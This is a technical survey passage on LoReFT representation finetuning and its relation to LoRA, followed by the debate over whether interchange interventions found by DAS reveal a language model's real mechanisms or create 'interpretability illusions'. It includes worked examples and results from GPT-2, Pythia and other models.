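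Orthogonality makes the edit easier to describe, because Wh + b gives the exact new coordinates. It also lets a user train separate parts of the subspace for separate purposes. The researchers trained four directions of a rank-8 edit to complete sentences in German and the other four to follow instructions. With all eight active, LLaMA-7B answered English questions with instructions in German. They give only a few sample answers, so it is unclear how reliably this works.

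### LoReFT as a kind of LoRA

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) classifies 382 finetuning methods by their formulas instead of their benchmark scores. For a single hidden vector, it describes LoReFT as an affine edit of rank r, meaning that LoReFT adds a constant and a linear function of the vector, with rank at most r, to the vector. The paper does not classify this as a geometrically new kind of change.

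The relation to LoRA is easiest to see in a simple case. Suppose that h is the output of one linear layer, h = Mx. Substituting this into the LoReFT formula gives

h′ = (M + Rᵀ(W − R)M)x + Rᵀb

The change to M is BA, where B = Rᵀ and A = (W − R)M, so it is a LoRA update of rank at most r. The last term changes the layer's bias. If LoReFT edited every token here, a user could merge the edit into the weights after training. People routinely do this with LoRA by replacing M with M + BA, and the finetuned model then runs as fast as the original.

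According to Li and colleagues, the main obstacle to merging LoReFT into the model's weights is that it acts only at selected positions. The same weight matrix is applied to every token, so no fixed change to it can edit the first and last five tokens of a prompt and leave the others alone. The residual stream also has no weight matrix of its own into which the edit could be merged.

Choosing which positions to edit is therefore the main thing LoReFT can do that an ordinary LoRA update can't. This also causes the small delay at inference.

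### Comparisons with LoRA since 2024

The models in the 2024 tests are now several generations old. Two comparisons from 2025 used models from the same period and produced conflicting results.

*HEFT* (Hill, 2025) finetuned a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion parameters on 9,427 training examples from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. After 20 epochs, the model answered 85.05% of the 3,270 test questions correctly with LoRA and 83.36% with LoReFT. LoReFT edited only layer 15, at rank 4, so it might have done better with more layers.

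Training took 2 hours and 19 minutes for LoReFT and 6 hours and 52 minutes for LoRA. This reduction in time is much smaller than the reduction in parameters because both methods still run the whole model on every example.

Hill also tried three epochs of LoRA followed by three of LoReFT, which gave 85.17% in 1 hour and 23 minutes. Hill takes this as evidence that the methods complement each other. But the combination answered just four more questions correctly than LoRA alone, and Hill didn't test LoRA after only three epochs, when it might already have been close to 85%.

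Zeng and colleagues found a large advantage for LoReFT on a task with little training data. They wanted a Llama 2 chat model to rely less on misleading text in its prompt. If a passage says that Sacramento is the capital of Harding County, for example, the model should point out the contradiction and give the answer it already knew. They trained on 200 questions, half of which the model could already answer without help, and edited layer 7 at rank 4. The table gives accuracy in percent.

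| Method | Contradictory passage (short / long) | Unhelpful passage (random / related) | Passage agrees with the model | Helpful passage (short / long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finetuning | 34.6 / 25.3 | 53.1 / 44.6 | 99.3 | 97.3 / 97.1 |
| LoRA | 31.7 / 27.4 | 52.2 / 47.3 | 97.7 | 95.5 / 89.8 |
| Full finetuning | 32.7 / 26.9 | 54.1 / 47.3 | 95.3 | 96.3 / 93.1 |
| LoReFT | 60.4 / 45.4 | 73.0 / 67.7 | 94.1 | 89.0 / 88.4 |
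| LoReFT with a gate | 60.9 / 61.2 | 73.2 / 68.9 | 99.1 | 98.2 / 97.0 |

LoReFT raised accuracy by 20 to 26 points on contradictory and unhelpful passages, where LoRA and full finetuning had almost no effect. The weak results for LoRA and full finetuning are a little surprising, and different training settings might have narrowed the gap.

These two studies and the GLUE results are consistent with LoReFT being better with few examples and LoRA with many, but LoReFT did best on the commonsense tasks after training on about 170,000 examples. Ostermann and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly compared methods for editing hidden states with one another or with prompting, and only rarely with finetuning.

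### A gate, and uses outside language models

The LoReFT row in the last table also shows a cost. Accuracy fell by 5 to 9 points on passages that the model had already handled well, because the edit acts on every prompt whether or not it needs one. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiplied the edit by a learned gate g:

h′ = h + g Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), with g = σ(w·h + c)

The sigmoid σ keeps g between 0 and 1. If g is 0.3, each coordinate moves 30% of the way to its new value. The gate has one weight for each number in h and one bias, so it adds 4,097 parameters.

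In tests, g averaged more than 0.7 for contradictory passages and less than 0.3 for passages that called for no change. Accuracy on these passages returned almost to its original level or slightly above it. Zeng and colleagues trained the gate on the answers and also on labels that marked which prompts needed an edit. Without those labels, the gated version reached only 41.1% and 36.5% on contradictory passages, well below LoReFT with no gate.

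Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning*, applied LoReFT to image classifiers that must learn new classes in stages without forgetting the old ones. They replaced the requirement that the rows of R be orthogonal with a penalty that pushes them towards orthogonality. In the hardest setting, where the model has to choose among all the classes learned so far, their method had the best average accuracy on six of seven datasets, mostly by less than a percentage point. They did not compare it with LoRA.

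In the "continual learning" experiment, Luo and colleagues trained the edit only on the first set of classes and then froze it. For later sets, they updated only the classifier, using the average features of each new class. Because the edit was frozen, it could not lose what it had learned from the first set, and the experiment does not show whether it could keep learning.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Parameter Finetuning*, used LoReFT on graph neural networks, which classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. When the test data differed from the training data, they edited only the representations of items whose predictions were uncertain. They had no labels at that point, so they trained the edit partly to reconstruct hidden features of the items. On the citation dataset citeseer, this gave 75.8% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best alternative.

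Their experiments also show an advantage of an edit that a user can undo. Two methods that adapted the weights to the new data lost more than 20% of their accuracy on the original citeseer data, although they lost less than 1% on three other datasets. LoReFT lost no accuracy on any of the four, because it leaves the weights unchanged and removing the edit restores the original model.

### What one direction can bring out

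An edit can be so small because the frozen model still does most of the computation. *ReFT* explores this by training an edit to make LLaMA-7B recite *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. At one layer, the edit sets the last prompt token's coordinate along a learned direction to a fixed value. It has 4,097 parameters, with 4,096 for the direction and one for the value.

At most layers, this was enough for the model to reproduce the first 2,048 tokens of the book without a mistake. It did much worse when the book's words were scrambled, and it could reproduce no more than 128 random tokens. LLaMA had very likely seen the book during pretraining, so the edit mainly had to trigger text already stored in the weights.

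In a second test, the researchers trained the same kind of edit on a list of prompts that differed only in an identification number, each paired with a random token as its answer. With a single edit at layer 20 of LLaMA-13B, the model recalled the answers for up to 256 pairs almost perfectly. The edit writes the same value for every prompt, so it cannot select the answer by itself. The later layers must be combining that value with the number in the prompt, a computation the model had no use for before the edit. The researchers therefore leave open whether LoReFT strengthens pathways the model already uses or creates new ones.

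## The objection that a swap can switch on a pathway the model does not use

Researchers cite a successful interchange intervention as evidence of how a model normally works, so whether it uses the model's existing pathways or creates new ones matters much more than it does for LoReFT. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argued that a swap can have the predicted effect through a pathway that is inactive on real inputs, which they called an "interpretability illusion".

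### How two idle directions combine

For an interchange intervention along a single direction v to change the output in the intended way, the two runs must differ along v, and the later layers must respond to a push along v. A direction that the network uses to carry a variable meets both conditions. But v can also meet them by mixing two directions that carry nothing to the output:

- A disconnected direction differs between the inputs, but the later layers ignore it because it lies in their null space.
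- A dormant direction has the same value on all the inputs, although the later layers would respond if it changed.

Swapping along either direction alone has no effect. Let v be the sum of the two directions divided by √2, and let δ be the difference between the source and the base along the disconnected direction. The difference along v is then δ/√2, so swapping along v moves the state by δ/2 along each of the two directions. Only the change along the dormant direction affects the later layers.

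If v lies at an angle α to the disconnected direction, the swap shifts the representation along the dormant direction by δ cos α sin α. This shift is largest at 45 degrees, when v contains equal parts of the two directions.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input. It turns a number x into the hidden state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x because h₂ is always zero. The table shows what happens when the base is 1 and the source is 5.

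| Direction swapped | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 0, 0), disconnected | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), dormant | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2, their mixture | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

For any base x and source x′, swapping the mixture has the same effect on the output as swapping the whole state, although the output ignores h₁ and no input changes h₂. The edited state is ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′.

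Makelov and colleagues point out a weakness in their own example. The axes can be rotated so that (1, 1, 0)/√2 is the axis that carries x, and (0, 0, 1) then becomes a mixture of a disconnected direction, (−1, 1, −2)/√6, and a dormant one, (−1, 1, 1)/√3. Nothing inside this small network gives a reason to prefer one description over the other. In a transformer, they argue, the boundaries between components such as attention heads and MLPs do give a reason, because different components seem to do different kinds of work.

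### A direction inside an MLP of GPT-2

MLPs have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 numbers and multiplies them by a matrix to get the 768 numbers it adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the larger space therefore have no effect on the MLP's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in indirect object identification. In this task, the model must complete texts such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues had traced how GPT-2 small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read the signal, attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues found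 that it contributed little.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position of the names inside that MLP, and another in the residual stream just after layer 8. In each test, the base and the source contained the same two names in opposite orders, so a successful swap should make GPT-2 give the wrong name. They measured how far the swap lowered the logit difference, the log odds of the right name against the wrong one. A drop of 100% makes the two names equally likely, and a larger drop makes the wrong one more likely. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that were not in the training data.

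| What they swapped | MLP: drop in logit difference (%) | MLP: answers flipped (%) | Residual stream: drop in logit difference (%) | Residual stream: answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8 | 0.0 | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7 | 4.2 | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its part outside the null space | 13.5 | 0.2 | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Its part inside the null space | 0 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.4 |

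Swapping the whole MLP state made GPT-2 slightly more confident in the right name, but swapping only one direction of that state removed almost half of the logit difference. Most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix ignores was removed. That part can't affect the output by itself, so it must have supplied the difference between the two runs. The two parts of the direction had similar lengths, 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that the theory predicts.

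The direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect in the same test. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later layer, so Makelov and colleagues used a substitute for the null space: the directions that do not affect where three of the name-copying heads attend. The component in this substitute space had a small effect because it can still influence other heads.

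### Why the critics trust the second direction

Makelov and colleagues ran several more checks on the residual-stream direction that DAS found. Without using DAS, they computed the direction that the copying heads' choice between the two names is most sensitive to. Its cosine similarity with the DAS direction was 0.78, whereas for random directions it would be about 0.03. About 91% of the DAS direction's length lay in the subspace that the heads read, compared with 50% for a random direction.

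They also checked which components write to the direction, and found that only the heads in layers 7 and 8 that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values for the two name orders. Makelov and colleagues then examined how the direction affected the copying heads on ordinary web text where its value was unusually high or low. The evidence for the direction therefore comes from what precedes and follows it in the network as well as from the effect of the swap.

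The location of the swap also matters. Everything that earlier layers add to the last token's state passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send the position signal around a swap made there. The signal normally bypasses the MLP, however. The MLP's output hardly distinguished the two name orders in ways that affected the copying heads, but it did so strongly after the swap.

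Another possible explanation of the MLP results is that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry the position of the names but have opposite effects on the output. Swapping the whole MLP would change both, and their effects would cancel, while swapping only one would reveal its effect. The sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction form such a pair. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, partly because there is no settled definition of the true explanation of a network's behavior, but they consider it unlikely that strong effects would often cancel so precisely.

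An experiment with random weights is further evidence against this explanation. Makelov and colleagues fed the residual stream into an MLP with random weights, trained a DAS direction on its hidden state, and added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction had. The random MLP's weights were never trained, so it cannot have learned to represent the position of the names. The effect seems to depend on the MLP's location, because the MLP receives a signal from the residual stream and its output can reach the heads that use that signal.

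They expect the same to be true of most MLPs between two components when the first passes a signal to the second through the residual stream. Such an MLP also receives the signal, so its hidden states differ between inputs, including along directions that its output matrix maps to zero. The output matrix can also produce any direction in the residual stream, so changing the hidden state along some direction will have the desired effect on later layers. DAS only has to combine these two kinds of direction.

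Using more dimensions didn't solve the problem. With 100 dimensions, DAS lowered the logit difference by 62% in the MLP and 190% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues then split each direction into its parts inside and outside the null space and swapped the larger subspace that all the parts span. This lowered the logit difference by 17% in the MLP and 200% in the residual stream. Swapping more of the MLP state had less effect, as one would expect if the 62% drop depended on separating directions that normally vary together.

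In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues tested factual recall in GPT2-XL, a larger model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained an MLP direction to replace one answer with the other, such as "Paris" with "Rome". The swaps often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the direction's null-space part or swapped the whole MLP state. They also showed that such swaps are closely related to rank-one edits of a model's weights.

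### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They think the examples show how networks distribute information over many numbers, and that a good method should be able to find them.

They first apply the null-space test to the copying network. The direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which does. Swapping with only the second part keeps 20% of the effect. If the base is 1 and the source is 5, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. They conclude that the test rejects a direction that Makelov and colleagues, who invented the test, regard as sound.

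Makelov and colleagues ran a slightly different test. They rescale such vectors to length one before swapping, whereas (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of only about 0.45. Rescaling it gives (0, 2, 1)/√5, and swapping along this direction restores the full effect. The output changes from 1 to 5, because the swap copies everything in the state that the output depends on. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' claim, in a footnote, that rescaling would make the result even worse for (0, 0, 1).

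The disputed direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also passes the rescaled test, because its part outside the null space also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the supposedly sound direction does. The example therefore shows that the null-space test can fail to distinguish the two kinds of direction, but not that it rejects sound ones. GPT-2's MLP is less degenerate, because its output depends on up to 768 dimensions of the hidden state instead of one.

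Their geometric argument doesn't depend on that calculation. The states a network produces form a limited set, which in the copying network is the line through (1, 0, 1). Nothing in training requires this set to be perpendicular to the null space of the next weights. A direction can therefore describe faithfully how the states vary and still have a large null-space component, which the next weights ignore. Such a component is not in itself a sign of a mistake.

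Wu and colleagues add that the copying network has more than one valid description. On axes that include (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2, it computes x − x + x, so a swap can replace x by changing either of the two positive copies. This is a version of the explanation in which effects cancel. It fits the copying network but is harder to apply to the random MLP, where training can't have produced the copies.

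### How strong the GPT-2 evidence is

Wu and colleagues also question whether the MLP direction succeeded. It flipped 4.2% of the answers, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of them right without a swap. They would normally take such a low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) to mean that DAS had found nothing. When they repeated the experiment, IIA was about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. It was about 11% at the layer's input and 48% at the output of its attention block, which agrees with the earlier finding that attention heads supply the signal. A researcher who used IIA to decide where to look would therefore have chosen the residual stream or the attention output over the MLP.

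They also warn that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although almost nothing has changed. This is a fair point about the measure, but GPT-2's predictions are far less evenly balanced than in that example. Its average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1, and a 46.7% drop would leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. The swap had a real effect, even if it rarely changed the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated the objection, arguing that several heads carry the position signal, so changing one component will seldom reverse the answer by itself.

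The criticism of the experiment on facts is more damaging. Each direction was trained on one pair of facts and tested on the same pair. The matching high-level algorithm returns the source's answer, and Wu and colleagues suspect that many directions could fit it. They would have trained DAS on many facts and tested it on others. Without a test on new facts, the experiment can show that DAS can force a particular answer by intervening on an MLP, but it is weak evidence that ordinary uses of DAS would be misleading.

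Overfitting doesn't explain the results on names so easily, because those tests used new names and a new template. Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS on sentences with only two names. The directions then worked much better on the training sentences than on new ones, but they still had little effect in layers far from those that carry the position signal.

Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues for the conference version of their paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024). They write that a swap "can fabricate such a variable" and that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. They kept the GPT-2 results and the term "illusion".

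Both groups locate the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither thinks the MLP there is an important source of it. They disagree about what a successful swap in a component like that MLP would mean. Wu and colleagues would regard it as interesting evidence of hidden causal structure, while Makelov and colleagues would regard it as an effect that the swap itself created.

Makelov and colleagues advise searching in the residual stream and checking a direction by more than its effect on the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) follows the advice to search in the residual stream. It also proposes choosing subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, so that values from different inputs can be combined without producing unnatural states. This safeguard is sensible, but in the copying network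 it would reject (0, 0, 1) as well as the disputed direction, because h₁ and h₃ are always equal there.

### Harmless and harmful departures from natural states

In the copying network, the disputed swap produces the state (3, 2, 1), and the supposedly sound swap produces (1, 0, 5). No input can produce either state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, ask how often interventions produce such states and when this matters.

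They prove that swapping coordinates always produces a natural state only if every combination of the coordinates' natural values is itself a natural state. Suppose the natural states fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. Among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the swapped coordinates avoids this problem.

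Edited states also depart from natural ones in language models. Grant and colleagues compared the two using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. They tested adding the average difference between two conditions, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and making the Boundless DAS swaps from the price-bracket task. All three gave larger distances than a comparison between two sets of natural states. Grant and colleagues note that this doesn't make the conclusions of those studies wrong.

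In their account, a departure v is harmless if it does not affect the later computation, as when v lies in the null space of the next weight matrix. They extend this to any later computation ψ by requiring ψ(h + v) = ψ(h) for every state h under study. A related case is a coordinate where only the sign matters. Swapping in a value of the same sign can produce a combination that never occurs naturally, but it has the same effect on the network as the original.

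Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural states but influences the output after the edit. Their example has three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if u₁ + u₂ + u₃ is positive. The natural states for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural states for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate none of the three, so no natural state activates u₃.

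Adding the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class-B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which u₁ and u₂ are zero and u₃ is 0.5. The network now answers A, but entirely through u₃, which it never uses for class A. This edit is a form of steering, but a swap can have the same effect if it inserts an unnatural combination of values.

As a check, Grant and colleagues move the edited state to the nearest mixture of natural class-A states. The third unit then becomes inactive and the network no longer answers A, which they take to confirm that the original effect depended on leaving the natural states. This check is weaker than it looks because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two class-A states, and the network doesn't assign that average to class A whether or not an edit produced it.

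They also describe effects of an edit that appear only in some contexts. In a larger version of the network, the same edit leads to answer A when a certain context value is low, but to a third answer, C, when that value exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the network gives C only when the value exceeds 1. A researcher who tested the edit only at low values would think it had no other effect. Finding every such case would require testing every possible context.

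One example from Grant and colleagues resembles the cancelling subspaces in the debate about GPT-2. The output is h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, so they normally cancel. The base (1, 1, 1, 1) gives an output of 1, and the source (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Swapping only the source's h₂ into the base gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. The swap produces the source's output without changing h₃ or h₄, which normally determine it. Grant and colleagues, like Makelov and colleagues, think such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

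### Training swaps to stay closer to natural states

To reduce departures, Grant and colleagues add a second term to the DAS loss. It compares the swapped state h′ with a target t, the average of natural states that already have the values the swap is supposed to produce:

L = L_DAS + ε(½‖h′ − t‖² − ½ cos(h′, t))

The first part of the new term penalises the swapped state's distance from the target, and the second rewards it for pointing in the same direction as the target. The number ε sets the weight of the term relative to producing the predicted answer. In the price-bracket task, natural prompts with the right values were rare, so the researchers generated one for each swap. Small values of ε brought the swapped states closer to the natural ones without lowering IIA.

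They also tried a version that applies only to the variables' subspaces, and tested it on a small network that sorts artificial states into ten classes. Ordinary DAS training gave an earth mover's distance of 0.032 along the two relevant dimensions and an IIA of 99.7%. Training on the new term alone reduced the distance to 0.007 and raised IIA to 99.9%. The new term also did better when they learned the subspaces on one group of classes and tested them on another with different spacing.

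Across 30 training runs, the distance during training accounted for 73% of the variation in IIA on the new classes, but the runs used three different losses, so part of this correlation may come from other differences between the losses. Averages can also be poor targets. In the three-unit example, the network does not assign the average of the class-A states to class A, so pulling swaps towards that average would be a mistake. Grant and colleagues say that smaller departures reduce the risk of activating hidden pathways but do not remove it.

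Their work shows that swaps learned by DAS do push a real language model out of its natural states, so the mechanism that worries Makelov and colleagues could occur in practice. It also supports Wu and colleagues on a narrower point. Leaving those states can be harmless, so a component in the null space is not enough to discredit a result.

It does not settle whether a successful swap shows how the unedited model works. In the copying network, the source produces the state (5, 0, 5). The sound swap differs from this by (−4, 0, 0) and the disputed one by (−2, 2, −4), but neither difference changes the output. Both swaps therefore support the claim that a swap along the direction controls the output. Only the disputed one relies on h₂, which never varies on real inputs, and this matters if the claim is about which numbers the network normally uses to pass x along. Grant and colleagues accept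 that whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim, and they offer no general way to detect harmful differences. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz still described the dormant-pathway interpretation as disputed.

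## How much of a learned effect belongs to the network

In the experiments on GPT-2, swapping a direction found by DAS changed the model's answer more than swapping the whole state did, both in the MLP and in the residual stream. This is puzzling, because swapping the whole state also copies everything in that direction. A larger effect therefore does not necessarily mean that the network relies more on the copied information, since part of the state would then matter more than the whole.

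### A benchmark where the part beats the whole

*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compares ways of finding directions on 29 grammar tasks, most of them adapted from SyntaxGym, an older collection of tests. Each task has pairs of sentence openings that differ in one feature and call for different next words. For example, "The author near the senators" calls for "is", while "The authors near the senators" calls for "are".

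Each method supplies one direction for a given layer and token position, and the test swaps the coordinate along it. The score is the change in the log odds of the two words:

score = log( p(y_b)/p(y_s) × p′(y_s)/p′(y_b) )

Here y_b and y_s are the words the base and the source call for, p is the model's probability before the swap, and p′ is its probability after it. If the odds are 9 to 1 for "is" before the swap and 9 to 1 for "are" after it, the score is log 81, or about 4.4. At each layer, Arora and colleagues took the method's average effect at the position where it was largest, then averaged these values over the layers.

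They used nine sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained on the same data. Each task had 400 training examples and 100 test examples. The table gives average results for the one-billion-parameter model.

| What the swap copies | Score | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 |
| Direction from a linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 |
| Difference of means | 3.17 | 3.09 |
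| Direction of greatest variation | 2.07 | 1.78 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Whole state | 4.23 | 4.29 |

The difference of means is the direction from the average state for one kind of sentence to the average for the other. The DAS score corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 46,000, and the score for whole-state patching to multiplying them by about 69. DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching, depending on model size.

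Wu and colleagues had found with an untrained LLaMA that DAS can produce effects of its own, so Arora and colleagues added control tasks, an idea from research on probes. A control task keeps the sentences but replaces the two answers with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give". Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control. DAS was less selective than the linear probe in the table because it was also good at making the model produce the arbitrary words. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's lead probably comes from having access to the model's outputs during training.

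A control task can reveal a problem with the method as a whole, but it doesn't measure how much of the effect at a particular layer and position comes from the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied that question in November 2026.

### Why a part can have a larger effect

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state. Let w be the gradient of the log odds, which gives the rate at which the source's answer gains on the base's as each number in the state increases. To first order, meaning that we treat the log odds as a linear function of the state, whole-state patching changes them by w·Δ. A swap along a direction d of length one moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so it changes the log odds by (w·d)(d·Δ). For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁ to dₙ, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

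w·Δ = (w·d₁)(d₁·Δ) + … + (w·dₙ)(dₙ·Δ)

One term can therefore exceed the total only if the other terms add up to a negative number.

In Tanyel and Ayvaz's two-coordinate example, the state changes by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1), at 45 degrees to the change.

| What the swap copies | Change in the state | Change in the log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
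| Coordinate along (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| Coordinate along (−0.383, 0.924) | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between Δ and w. Swapping along it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, although the base and the source have the same value there. The perpendicular direction moves that coordinate back by the same amount, which is why its effect is negative. This negative effect can therefore arise just from how the swap divides the state, without a separate mechanism in the network that opposes the answer. The direction along which the two inputs differ, (1, 0), has an effect of exactly 1, so the larger effect doesn't come from isolating the variable more cleanly.

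If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, whole-state patching has no effect, but swapping along the direction at 45 degrees still changes the log odds by 0.5. Makelov and colleagues described this combination of a disconnected and a dormant direction.

In general, if θ is the angle between the gradient and the change in the state, the largest effect of a single direction, divided by the effect of the whole, is

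½(1 + 1/cos θ)

This gives 1.207 at 45 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. The formula also holds for a set of input pairs if their gradients all point the same way. If the gradients differ, one direction may not suit all the pairs, and its best average effect can be smaller than that of the whole state.

The network and the inputs determine the range of possible effects, and the training loss determines which effect in that range DAS learns. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the right answer on the source input. A swap that reproduced the source run exactly would still have a cross-entropy loss of 0.22, so training could lower the loss by pushing the probability above 0.8. A squared-error loss with the source run's log odds as its target would be zero for the same swap, so training could not lower it further.

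### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz first tested this account on the last state before the output, from which the model computes its next word. Patching the whole state at this point reproduces the source run's output exactly, so the effect of the patch equals the total effect, which is the change in the log odds when the source input replaces the base input.

The experiments covered 14 models, with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks from CausalGym and other published work. Excluding cases with too few test pairs or no clear total effect left 1,168 combinations of model and task. In 1,124 of these, a search found a direction whose effect exceeded the total effect.

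DAS with cross-entropy exceeded the total effect in 1,096 of those 1,124 cases. Its median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With a squared-error loss that targeted the total effect, the median difference from it was 3.0%. The loss used in Concept DAS, a steering method trained to match the source run's full distribution over next words, gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times the total effect. All three losses were tested with the same models, data and initial directions, so the large excess under cross-entropy must come from the choice of loss.

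The angle between the gradient and the average change in the state also predicted how large the excess could get. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, for which the formula gives a maximum of 3.3 times the total effect. Predictions made from the angle before training differed from the largest effect the search found by a median of 2.1 to 5.6%, except in Gemma-2-9B, which caps its final logits.

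The few exceptions fit the account too. In 27 of the 28 cases where DAS could have exceeded the total effect but didn't clearly do so, the base's answer was "ever", and the models already gave it a probability well below 1%. Making an unlikely word even less likely increases the log odds but hardly lowers the cross-entropy, so training barely favored it.

DAS still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases after Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt CausalGym's number-agreement pairs so that only the subject's number changed. In the original pairs, the source and the base could also have different nouns, such as "senators" and "minister". This second difference was another possible explanation for the excess, because it could work against the change in number.

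The excess also remained on new inputs of the same kind. In the two-name version of indirect object identification, directions trained on some sentence templates exceeded the total effect on other templates in all 13 models tested. Larger changes between training and testing often removed the excess, but mostly because no direction then exceeded the total effect.

With twenty names, no single direction exceeded the total effect, because the gradients for different pairs of names point in different directions. DAS with a 16-dimensional subspace again exceeded the total effect in every model, by 13 to 60%, so larger subspaces do not prevent this.

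### Inside the network

Patching the whole state at an earlier site (one position at one layer) usually produces only part of the total effect, because the other positions keep their values from the base run. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this local effect on 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters. DAS trained with cross-entropy produced a larger effect at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At those sites, the median excess was 0.14 times the total effect.

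In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B completes a movie review that says either "sweet" and "cherished" or "vile" and "hated". At layer 10, patching the whole state at the verb produces 9% of the total effect, while swapping one DAS direction there produces 86%.

Much of the excess comes from attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated the swaps with the later attention weights, which determine how much each position draws from the others, fixed at their base-run values. This removed 58% of the summed excess over all the sites but only 10% of the summed effect of whole-state patching. At the verb in the movie review, the DAS effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09. The swap along the learned direction had made later attention heads draw more on the verb, whereas copying the verb's real state from the other review does not.

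In one training run, the direction also had this effect only when the source review was negative. When the source was positive, the same swap produced 0.03 of the total effect. If the model used this direction to carry sentiment from the verb, the swap should work with both positive and negative sources.

Whole-state patching at a single position could also understate what the network does there if the position matters only in combination with another. Tanyel and Ayvaz therefore measured how much the position adds when they also patch another part of the sentence, and used whichever result was larger. The DAS effect still exceeded this reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,300 of them, the DAS direction had a detectable positive effect even though whole-state patching had none in its best combination. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect.

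The choice of loss also mattered inside the network. Directions trained with a squared error on the total effect overshot the local effect by nearly as much as those trained with cross-entropy, because the total effect is the wrong target at most sites. Directions trained with a squared error on the local effect came close to it. This is partly expected, since a direction trained to have a certain effect should have roughly that effect.

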